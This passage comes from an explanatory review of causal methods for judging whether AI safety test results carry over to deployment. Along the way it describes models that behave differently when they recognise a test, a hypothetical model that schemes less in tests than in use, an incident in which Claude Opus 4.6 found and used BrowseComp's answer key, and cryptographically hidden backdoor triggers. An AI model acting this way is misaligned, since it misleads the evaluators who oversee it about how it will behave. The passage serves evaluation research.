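q(r_d − r_d′) > 1 − p.

Since q can't exceed p and the utilities differ by at most 1, observers can rule something out only if Z had the value z in more than half of the observed cases. But release decisions often concern conditions that were rare or absent in the test. If Z stands for real power to do harm, p is close to zero in any safe test and the difference is close to −1, its lowest possible value.

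Relaxing the assumptions gives looser bounds. If the medical AI's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 for any event, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90 percent of the time when that measure indicates health, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If observers know only that the mechanism behind some variable will change, but not how, they can't rule out any decision. Observing the agent in several settings helps, as does knowing some of the causal structure.

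This result limits what anyone can infer from an agent's behaviour under these assumptions, without looking inside the agent or knowing more about how it represents the world. It does not mean that agents are unpredictable in practice. The negative conclusions still hold if a coding agent doesn't consistently maximise anything, but the positive ones may not. Its behaviour then has even more possible explanations, so a decision that observers couldn't rule out before remains possible. But a decision they had ruled out may become possible again, in which case a safety guarantee based on the theorem would fail.

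### Rare conditions in black-box tests

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* also compares two models that the tests may fail to tell apart, but examines how many tests would be needed to distinguish them. One model is safe, and the other behaves identically except on inputs with a *trigger*, a feature that is rarer in the test than in deployment, such as snow in the paper's driving example.

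Suppose the trigger is a live database that appears in 1 of every 10,000 test inputs. The chance that 1,000 random tests include it at least once is

1 − 0.9999^1000 = 9.5 percent.

There is a 9.5 percent chance that 1,000 tests will give different results for the two models. In the other 90.5 percent of cases, the results are the same, so no analysis of them can tell the models apart. Raising the chance of a difference to 95 percent takes about 30,000 tests.

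The paper turns this into a minimum error. If the trigger has probability ε in the test and δ in deployment, and raises the rate of harm by L, then any method of estimating the deployment rate from m random tests has an average error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for one of the two models. Suppose live databases appear in 10 percent of deployment sessions and the unsafe agent always deletes files there. The bound is then 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points. The real position is worse. If neither agent ever deletes files elsewhere, the true rates are 0 and 10 percent. An evaluator who saw no deletions would do best to report about 4.75 percent, which gives an average error of about 4.75 points for either agent. The paper's bound is therefore valid here but loose.

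The argument assumes that evaluators have no access to deployment inputs. A developer who draws test cases from recent logs, as OpenAI did in its simulations, would find a live database in about one case in ten and would almost certainly encounter one in 1,000 tests. Logs don't help if the trigger is something the test can't reproduce.

If evaluators choose their inputs instead of sampling at random, the paper proves a minimum error of (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about two in 100,000 in this example. This bound is much smaller because it depends on how rare the trigger is in the test, not on how common it is in deployment. The proof places the triggers at random so that no search strategy can find them faster, but this also makes them, on average, as rare in deployment as in the test.

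The paper uses cryptography to get a large gap even against evaluators who choose their inputs. Here the trigger is an input that only someone with a secret key can construct, and such inputs appear all the time in deployment. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, evaluators without the key have almost no chance of finding one, unless they can run the function that the model uses to check for the trigger. This proves that such a model could exist, but the paper says that its results concern worst cases and don't imply that ordinary training produces such models.

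As a remedy, the paper proposes a *white-box* test, in which evaluators probe the model's internal state to detect when the trigger is active. The paper's formula for correcting the probe's mistakes contains an error. Suppose the trigger is active in 10 percent of deployment inputs, harm occurs on all of those and no others, and the probe is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the trigger is active. The published formula then gives a harm rate of about 1.2 percent instead of 10 percent. The derivation leaves out the share of inputs the probe puts into each group, and weighting by those shares corrects the formula. Looking inside the model may still help, but the published sample sizes are not a reliable guide to how many cases evaluators need.

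### The Evaluation Differential

The trigger in these arguments could be anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues narrow the question to how behaviour changes when a model gets the same task in a different context. They define the *Evaluation Differential* (ED) for a task x as

ED(x) = P_T(x) − P_D(x),

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is the rate in contexts that resemble ordinary use. Averaging over a set of tasks gives the ED for a whole test. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a model could have a large one for deception and none for refusals.

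P_D is not yet the deployment rate, because both contexts use the same sandbox tasks, and a larger share of these are infeasible than in deployment. A developer could estimate P_D separately for each kind of task and then weight the estimates with the transport formula.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score does not determine the ED. In a test where half the contexts are test-like and half resemble ordinary use, one model might misbehave every time in the test-like contexts and never in the others, while a second misbehaves half the time in both. Both models score 50 percent, but the ED is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

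The proof is correct, but it applies only to scores that pool the two kinds of context. Reporting a separate score for each kind would reveal the difference. A more basic problem is that most safety tests include no contexts resembling ordinary use, so they provide no estimate of P_D.

The ED affects some safety claims more than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four kinds:

- *ED-stable* claims survive. If an agent deleted a file in the sandbox, it can delete files under those conditions, whatever it does elsewhere. A claim that the deployment rate is no higher than the test rate also survives if there is evidence that the test makes the behaviour more likely.
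- *ED-degraded* claims become weaker. "The agent deletes files in 3 percent of sessions" may have to become a range, or a bound in one direction.
- *ED-inverted* claims fail. The test rate is below a safety limit, but the deployment rate is above it.
- *ED-undetermined* claims are those for which nobody can estimate the ED, perhaps because the task exists only as a test.

In their hypothetical example of an inverted claim, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10 percent. Other evidence suggests an ED of −20 percentage points, because the test suppresses scheming. The deployment rate is then 5 − (−20) = 25 percent, well over the limit. The general condition for inversion is ED < P_T − τ, where P_T is the test rate and τ is the limit. This is P_D > τ rearranged, where P_D is the deployment rate, so the developer still has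 to estimate P_D, which is the difficult part.

### An audit for safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), which produces a more limited claim instead of a new score. It has five steps:

1. The auditor writes down the exact claim, the behaviour it concerns, the scoring rule, any safety limit, the intended use and the model version.
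2. The auditor builds a set of test-like contexts and a set that resembles deployment. Human raters and a language model try to tell them apart, which helps to list the cues that distinguish them.
3. The auditor gathers the available evidence of test recognition, such as the model's behaviour, its statements and, with the developer's help, its internal activations.
4. The auditor runs the same tasks in the deployment-like contexts, estimates the ED with a margin of error, and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which of them matter.
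5. The auditor publishes the original claim beside the restricted one and explains the change.

An outside auditor could do most of this with ordinary access to the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied TRACE only to published reports of past incidents. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, then found the answer key and used it. TRACE keeps the claim that the model achieved its score under those conditions but weakens any conclusion about how well it does ordinary research, where there is no answer key to find.

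A claim about Anthropic's destructive-coding test has been classified as a candidate for inversion because the model's activations showed signs that it recognised the test. This goes further than the evidence, since nobody had measured whether recognition changed the model's behaviour in this test. "Undetermined" would be a better label until someone runs the tasks in deployment-like contexts.

The audit depends most on the second step. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a model may detect differences that human raters miss, and they recommend trying several versions of the deployment-like contexts. Developers might also tune a model to the cues that auditors are known to remove. If the auditor can't build a defensible substitute for deployment, TRACE labels the claim undetermined. A claim about how the coding agent behaves when it has real power to do harm would probably get this label.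 The developer would then have only the bounds, with the full share of such sessions added to the upper bound.

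## Can the causal graph be known well enough to rely on?

Transport formulas, bounds and proofs of impossibility all start from a selection diagram that the analyst supplies. The coding agent's diagram was correct only because the agent is invented. For a real agent, nobody can list every factor in a session that makes deletion more likely, let alone draw the arrows between those factors.

At one level the graph is known, since a language model computes its output from its input through a fixed sequence of operations. But the developer needs a short list of summary variables, such as task feasibility and write access, and can't tell from the model's code which ones are enough.

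In *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025) recommend causal graphs for evaluating language models but concede that the available data often leave the graph "severely underdetermined". They argue that an imperfect causal model can still be useful as long as it doesn't directly conflict with the data, and that researchers can refine it over time. This standard is sensible for designing an experiment but too lenient for a release decision, because two diagrams in the schools example fitted the same data equally well and only one gave a valid transport formula.

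### What data can test

*Classifying Causal Structures* (2023) explains that data rule out a causal graph if they violate an independence that the graph implies. If no variables are hidden, the graph places no other constraints on the data. The coding agent's diagram, for instance, implies that task feasibility and write access are independent within each setting, which the developer can check in existing logs.

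Several different graphs can pass the same checks. The chain A → B → C, the same chain reversed, and the fork A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and they imply no other independence. According to *Causal Discovery over High-Dimensional Structured Hypothesis Spaces with Causal Graph Partitioning* (2024), an algorithm that infers a graph from observations can therefore only narrow it down to a class of graphs with the same independences.

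Hidden variables make a graph harder to check against data. *Entropic Inequality Constraints from e-separation Relations in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2021) notes that a graph's constraints on the data are easy to check when all the variables are observed, and derives inequalities that still apply when some are not. But tests of independence can't detect some mistakes. For example, if neglected projects both make tasks infeasible and encourage deletion, the true diagram contains a hidden common cause of Z and Y. Adding it removes none of the diagram's independences, because an arrow already joins Z to Y.

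The most important assumption is that no selection node points at Y. The developer can test it only with records of model m in deployment, which don't exist before release.

The developer can run the same comparison on the previous model. Suppose that model deleted files in 30 percent of infeasible sandbox tasks with write access, but in only 12 percent of such tasks in real use. Then the diagram was missing something for the old model and probably is for the new one. Matching rates would be encouraging, though a new model may react to a feature that the old one ignored. Releasing the new model to a small group of users would test the diagram directly, but the model might delete files during the test.

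### Randomising the harness

Evaluators have an advantage over medical researchers because they write most of what the model sees. They can randomly vary one feature of the harness and keep the rest fixed. If the deletion rate then differs by more than chance would explain, the difference is the effect of that feature.

Evaluators can also vary many features at once. Suppose there are ten, including a stated deadline, the use of sub-agents and a rule against deleting files, and evaluators toss a coin in every run to decide whether to include each one. In 2,000 runs, each feature is present in about 1,000 and absent from the rest. With a deletion rate of about 6.5 percent, the standard error of each feature's effect is about 1.1 percentage points, so a feature that changes the rate by four points would usually be detectable. The same 2,000 runs would provide only about two for each of the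 1,024 possible combinations. Evaluators can therefore learn which arrows to draw with far fewer runs than they would need to fill every stratum.

A feature with no average effect may still matter, because effects in opposite directions can cancel. This happened when Gringras averaged the effect of map-reduce on sycophancy over several models. Evaluators therefore also have to test combinations of features, which takes more runs.

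Randomisation can also expose a hidden common cause. Evaluators could copy projects from real sessions with feasible tasks, make a random half of the tasks infeasible by removing a required file, and run the old agent on all of them. If the agent deletes far more files in naturally infeasible sessions than on the artificially infeasible tasks, either something besides infeasibility, such as neglect, contributes to the deletions, or the artificial obstacle differs from natural ones.

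None of this helps with a feature that every test shares, such as the lack of real power to do harm, or with one that nobody thought to vary. If an unexplained difference turns up, the complete-input argument at least narrows the search for its cause to the model's input and the environment's responses.

### Separating sets in dense graphs

A realistic graph of a model's behaviour would probably contain a great many arrows. *On the Unlikelihood of D-Separation* (Feigenbaum, Arpit and colleagues, 2024) analyses random graphs in which each variable has a fixed probability of sending an arrow to each later one. For two variables that can be d-separated, it derives upper limits on the probability that a given subset of the other variables separates them. If the density of arrows is fixed, these limits shrink exponentially as the graph grows. Algorithms that discover graphs by searching for separating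 sets therefore usually have low precision or take exponentially long, except on extremely sparse graphs.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each variable goes in the subset. If a variable W is directly connected to both A and B, the subset can separate them only if it excludes W when W is a collider and includes W otherwise, so the coin toss gives the wrong result half the time. With arrows between 30 percent of pairs, W is connected to both with probability 0.09 and therefore prevents separation with probability 0.045. With 100 variables like W, each equally likely to be connected to both, the chance that none of them prevents separation is 0.955^100, or about 1 percent. Longer paths reduce it further.

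This result is a problem for a developer who hopes that an algorithm will find the right conditioning set in logs. It matters much less to an analyst who already has a diagram, because it concerns how rare separating sets are among all subsets, not whether one exists. If no selection node points at Y and nothing relevant is hidden, the direct causes of Y and the treatment together always form an S-admissible set, however dense the graph is. Selection nodes also differ from the variables in a random graph because they have no incoming arrows and point at mechanisms that differ between the settings. The evaluators chose many of these mechanisms. For example, if they adopt the product's own system prompt, the selection node for the system prompt disappears.

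A dense graph instead causes trouble with overlap, because conditioning on every cause of deletion would leave most strata empty. A smaller set of variables may be enough when only a few mechanisms differ between testing and deployment. *Generalizing experimental findings* (2022) cites an algorithm by Correa and colleagues that lists all the admissible sets in a diagram, from which the developer could choose the easiest one to measure. It adds that when no adjustment works, other strategies sometimes do, such as using proxies for a hidden variable.

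### The Russian roulette argument

The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, accepts the mathematics of selection diagrams but thinks they require researchers to know too much. If a trial in men found that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease, he says, researchers using selection diagrams to extend that finding to women would have to know and measure every cause of heart disease that differs between men and women. He would rather carry over the size of the effect, which in this case is zero.

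The difficulty is that an effect's size depends on the scale used to measure it. In Huitfeldt's example, a trial in Russia randomly assigns some people to play Russian roulette once a year. Within the year, 18 percent of the players die, compared with 1 percent of the others. In Norway, where nobody plays, 0.5 percent of people die each year. The aim is to predict what percentage of Norwegians would die each year if they all played.

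| Measure of the effect | Value in Russia | Predicted deaths in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.18 / 0.01 = 18 | 9% |
| Odds ratio | 21.7 | 9.8% |
| Survival ratio | 0.82 / 0.99, roughly 5/6 | 17.1% |
| Risk difference | 17 percentage points | 17.5% |

Huitfeldt argues that only the survival ratio has a structural meaning here, because five of the revolver's six chambers are empty in both Russia and Norway. Researchers would still have to adjust for anything that changes the effect, such as drunk players who miss, but there are far fewer of these factors than causes of death that differ between the two countries.

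His medical example is a drug that raises the risk of an allergic reaction from 1 to 2 percent. A patient with a peanut allergy already has a 10 percent risk. Carrying over the risk ratio would put the patient's risk with the drug at 20 percent, while the survival ratio gives 10.9 percent. The second figure is more plausible if the drug affects only people with a separate predisposition to react to it.

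Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, moved the example to Los Angeles and New York. In Los Angeles, 17.5 percent of players and 1 percent of non-players die. In New York, where the game is forbidden, 5 percent of people die. Since mortality differs between the cities even without the game, the simplest diagram has a selection node pointing at death, and the effect can't be transported. Up to this point they agree with Huitfeldt.

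They then split death into its causes. Let X be playing the game, B the bad luck of firing the loaded chamber, and H any fatal health problem. The equation for death is

Y = H or (X and B).

The selection node now points only at H, and nothing connects H with B. Among people who would survive without playing, the share whom the game kills is just the probability of B, which is the same in both cities. The Los Angeles trial gives

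(17.5 − 1) / 99 = 1/6.

In New York, 5 percent would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the other 95 percent, so the predicted death rate is 5 + 95/6 = 20.8 percent. The survival ratio gives the same answer, but this calculation derives it from stated assumptions about how people die. In his LessWrong post of the same title, Cinelli describes the missing knowledge as functional constraints on the outcome's equation. An ordinary diagram can't express these constraints because it records that X affects Y but not how.

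The equation also assumes that the game never saves anyone. Suppose analysts drop this assumption but still assume that the game would kill the same share of would-be survivors in both cities, and save the same share of those who would otherwise die. The Los Angeles trial then gives only a range for New York, from 16.8 to 20.8 percent. A second trial can narrow this to a single number. Suppose that in Chicago 25 percent of players and 10 percent of non-players die. The two trials give two equations with two unknowns, which together imply that the game kills a sixth of would-be survivors and saves nobody. If only 5 percent of Chicago's non-players had died, the solution would include a probability of −1.03, which is impossible, so the shares could not be the same everywhere.

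Cinelli and Pearl tried the method on trials of vitamin A for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, about 8 in 1,000 children died with the supplement and 11 without it. In West Java, about 46 in 1,000 died without it. Assuming that vitamin A never causes a death, they predicted that 33 in 1,000 would die with it in West Java, with a 95 percent interval of 25 to 44. The actual figure was 32. Reusing the Aceh rate would have given a prediction of 8. This result is encouraging, but the outcome was already known, and one success is little evidence that the method works for other treatments. Cinelli and Pearl also warn that the method's key condition fails if many children die of causes that vitamin A can't prevent.

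Neither side writes about AI, but the choice of scale matters for AI too. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used relative changes between two simulations, which amounts to carrying over a risk ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old agent deletes files in 1 percent of simulated sessions and a new one in 3 percent, and that files disappear in 4 percent of the old agent's real sessions. Carrying over the risk ratio of 3 gives a prediction of 12 percent for the new agent. This is right if the simulation misses three quarters of each agent's deletions.

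But suppose the simulation is accurate and the extra deletions come from users' own clean-up scripts, which run whichever agent is in use. If the two causes of deletion are independent, the survival ratio carries over, and the prediction is

1 − 0.96 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 5.9 percent.

The developer can't tell from the rates alone which prediction is right, and has to find out why files disappear more often in deployment. This is difficult because a revolver's mechanism is far better understood than an agent's. The causes also may not be independent, since a messy project could lead both the scripts and the agent to delete files.

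### Variables extracted from text

Many variables that might explain an agent's behaviour have no equivalent of the birth certificate from which a medical trial can record a patient's age. "Task pressure", meaning how strongly a situation pushes the agent to finish regardless of the consequences, exists only as a reader's judgement of the text, and in practice the reader is usually a language model.

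Errors in labeling pressure weaken the correction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent deletes files in 10 percent of high-pressure tasks and 1 percent of other tasks. High-pressure tasks make up 80 percent of the test and 20 percent of deployment, so the deletion rate is 8.2 percent in the test and 2.8 percent in deployment. Suppose also that a classifier labels pressure correctly 80 percent of the time in both settings.

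In the test, the deletion rate is 9.5 percent among tasks that the classifier labels high-pressure and 5.5 percent among the others, because each group contains many wrongly labelled tasks. In deployment, the classifier labels 32 percent of tasks high-pressure. Reweighting by the labels therefore gives

0.32 × 9.5 + 0.68 × 5.5 = 6.8 percent,

which closes only about a quarter of the gap between 8.2 and 2.8. In the graph, the path S → pressure → Y stays open, because the analyst has conditioned on the label and not on the pressure itself.

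If the developer knows how often the classifier errs, algebra recovers the true rates of 10 and 1 percent and the true deployment share of 20 percent. Estimating the error rates takes a sample of careful hand labels from both settings, because the rates may differ if evaluators state pressure openly ("you have ten minutes") and users only hint at it. The correction also requires that, among tasks with the same true pressure, the classifier's mistakes be unrelated to deletion. A classifier that reads the whole transcript may fail this requirement. It is safer to label pressure from the user's request alone, because a deletion later in the transcript can make the task look desperate in hindsight.

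A larger sample doesn't correct bias in the labels when there are no trustworthy labels to compare them against. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model judge that favours long answers. Without unbiased human ratings, judging more answers only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. This example concerns a biased outcome, but the same is true of a biased label for task pressure.

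Two variables may also be impossible to tell apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a method that learns concepts from changes in texts can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Evaluators create the same problem if they attach a deadline to every infeasible task and to no feasible ones. They can avoid it by assigning deadlines independently of whether a task is feasible.

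### When adding variables backfires

Conditioning on a collider or an irrelevant proxy can make a correct prediction wrong, as the language-skill example showed. A study of simulated users suggests that something similar can happen when a language model plays the user, as in some safety tests.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a simulated user may turn into a different person depending on what happens to it. A model told to play a 30-year-old man might become a serious athlete when a health coach talks in technical terms, and someone less active when the coach talks more generally. Lin and colleagues call this change *user drift*. If the second man is happier with his coach, either the coaching or the difference between the two men could be the reason. In a trial with real people, the participants' pasts are already fixed, so random assignment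 leaves only chance differences between the groups.

The researchers tested six models in two kinds of experiment. In the first, each simulated user read one of two leading statements and then answered a political survey question. In the second, the user talked about a book or film with an assistant instructed to be either positive or negative about it, then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Each user started with only an age and a sex, taken from real respondents. Most models simulated 100 users, with 30 trials per user.

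To detect drift, the researchers asked about *negative control outcomes*, which are things that neither treatment could change in a real person, such as race. They measured how far the answers differed between the two treatments using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' frequencies. If 50 percent of users give one of two possible answers after the first treatment and 70 percent do after the second, the distance is 0.2. The researchers then added attributes to the users' descriptions two at a time and repeated the experiment, starting with general demographic attributes and moving on to answers to 20 questions chosen for their relevance to the treatment and the outcome.

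Most models showed considerable drift at the start. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift for several models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Drift fell once the descriptions included religion, and fell further with the targeted questions. In the conversations about books and films, drift declined for many combinations of model and dataset, but GPT-OSS-20B's mostly stayed flat.

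This supports choosing variables for their relevance, but it is only indirect evidence about transport formulas. Lin and colleagues note that putting an attribute in a prompt differs from statistical conditioning. Adding the attribute changes the person the model plays, whereas a transport formula regroups existing cases. Less drift also doesn't prove that the estimated effect is right, and a badly chosen control question can miss drift altogether.

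The study also shows a limit to what randomisation can achieve in a simulated test. Evaluators may give two coding agents the same simulated user, but a more technical agent could lead the simulator to play a more expert user, who interrupts sooner. Evaluators could check for this by asking the simulated user, in a separate branch of the conversation, how many years of experience they have. The answers should not depend on which agent the user was talking to.

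### Doing without the full graph

Some methods need less causal knowledge, or a different kind. In an example from *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, every variable is a digit from 0 to 9, and the outcome is a noisy subtraction that wraps around at ten:

source: Y = X₁ − X₂ + noise,

target: Y = X₃ − X₂ + noise.

No subset of the three inputs predicts Y in the same way in both domains, so conditioning on the inputs cannot make the results carry over. But both domains use the same subtraction. Someone who knows which inputs it uses in each domain can learn it from the source data and then apply it with X₃ in place of X₁. The paper calls this *module transportability*.

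In an AI version, a rule against deleting files might appear in the user's message during the test and in a project file during deployment. If the agent follows the rule equally well in both places, the developer can carry over the rule's measured effect. But equal compliance is an assumption, and it would fail if the harness dropped the project file before calling a sub-agent.

*Circuit transportability* extends the idea to several modules. In the paper's example, the source data show how to find the larger of two numbers, the smaller, and their difference. Repeating these three operations in the right order gives the greatest common divisor, although no single mechanism in the source computes it.

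Both methods still require a graph, along with knowledge of which mechanisms match. A third version replaces that knowledge with a small amount of labelled data from the target. It builds many candidate predictors from the source mechanisms and keeps the one that does best on the target data. The extra error from not knowing the structure is at most on the order of

√(T³ log T / n),

where T is the number of variables in the target's circuit and n is the number of labelled target cases. Doubling the length of the circuit therefore takes more than eight times as many cases for the same guarantee.

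The paper's main theory assumes discrete variables, no hidden common causes and no impossible combinations of values. Its experiments used randomly drawn causal models and the arithmetic task, on which the method came close to the best achievable accuracy. The experiments don't show that a language model's behaviour in deployment divides into modules that a test can measure. Before a release, the labelled target cases would have to come from a pilot.

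Developers can learn something from many test settings even without target data. Cinelli and Pearl's Chicago trial showed how a second source can refute an assumption of sameness, and evaluators can build a new sandbox far more cheaply than doctors can run another trial. Suppose the agent's deletion rate for feasible tasks with write access is 3 percent in one sandbox and 9 percent in another. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the diagram is missing a feature that differs between the two. Agreement across twenty sandboxes would support the diagram, but only for the features that vary among them.

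### The case for causal methods in evaluation

Three position papers from 2025 and 2026 argue for much wider use of causal methods on language models. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, software that decides which model answers each query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may look worse in the logs even if it would do better on every query. Frauen and colleagues cite research in which correcting for how past queries were assigned improved routing, but they describe most of their own proposals as opportunities for future work.

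Leeb and colleagues want evaluators to state their causal assumptions so that others can test them. In one of their examples, a chatbot correctly tells a gangster that he can collect enough protection money before dinner, but only because several arithmetic mistakes cancel out. A test that scores only the final answer would not detect those mistakes. They also found that the number of papers on reasoning in language processing has grown much faster than the number that also mention causality. This shows how rarely researchers use causal vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how much using it would improve their predictions.

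Joshi and colleagues sort claims about what happens inside a model by the evidence each requires. If certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request, that supports a claim about correlation. To claim that the activations affect refusal, researchers have to change them and see whether refusal changes, and the result covers only the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make causal claims with only correlational evidence.
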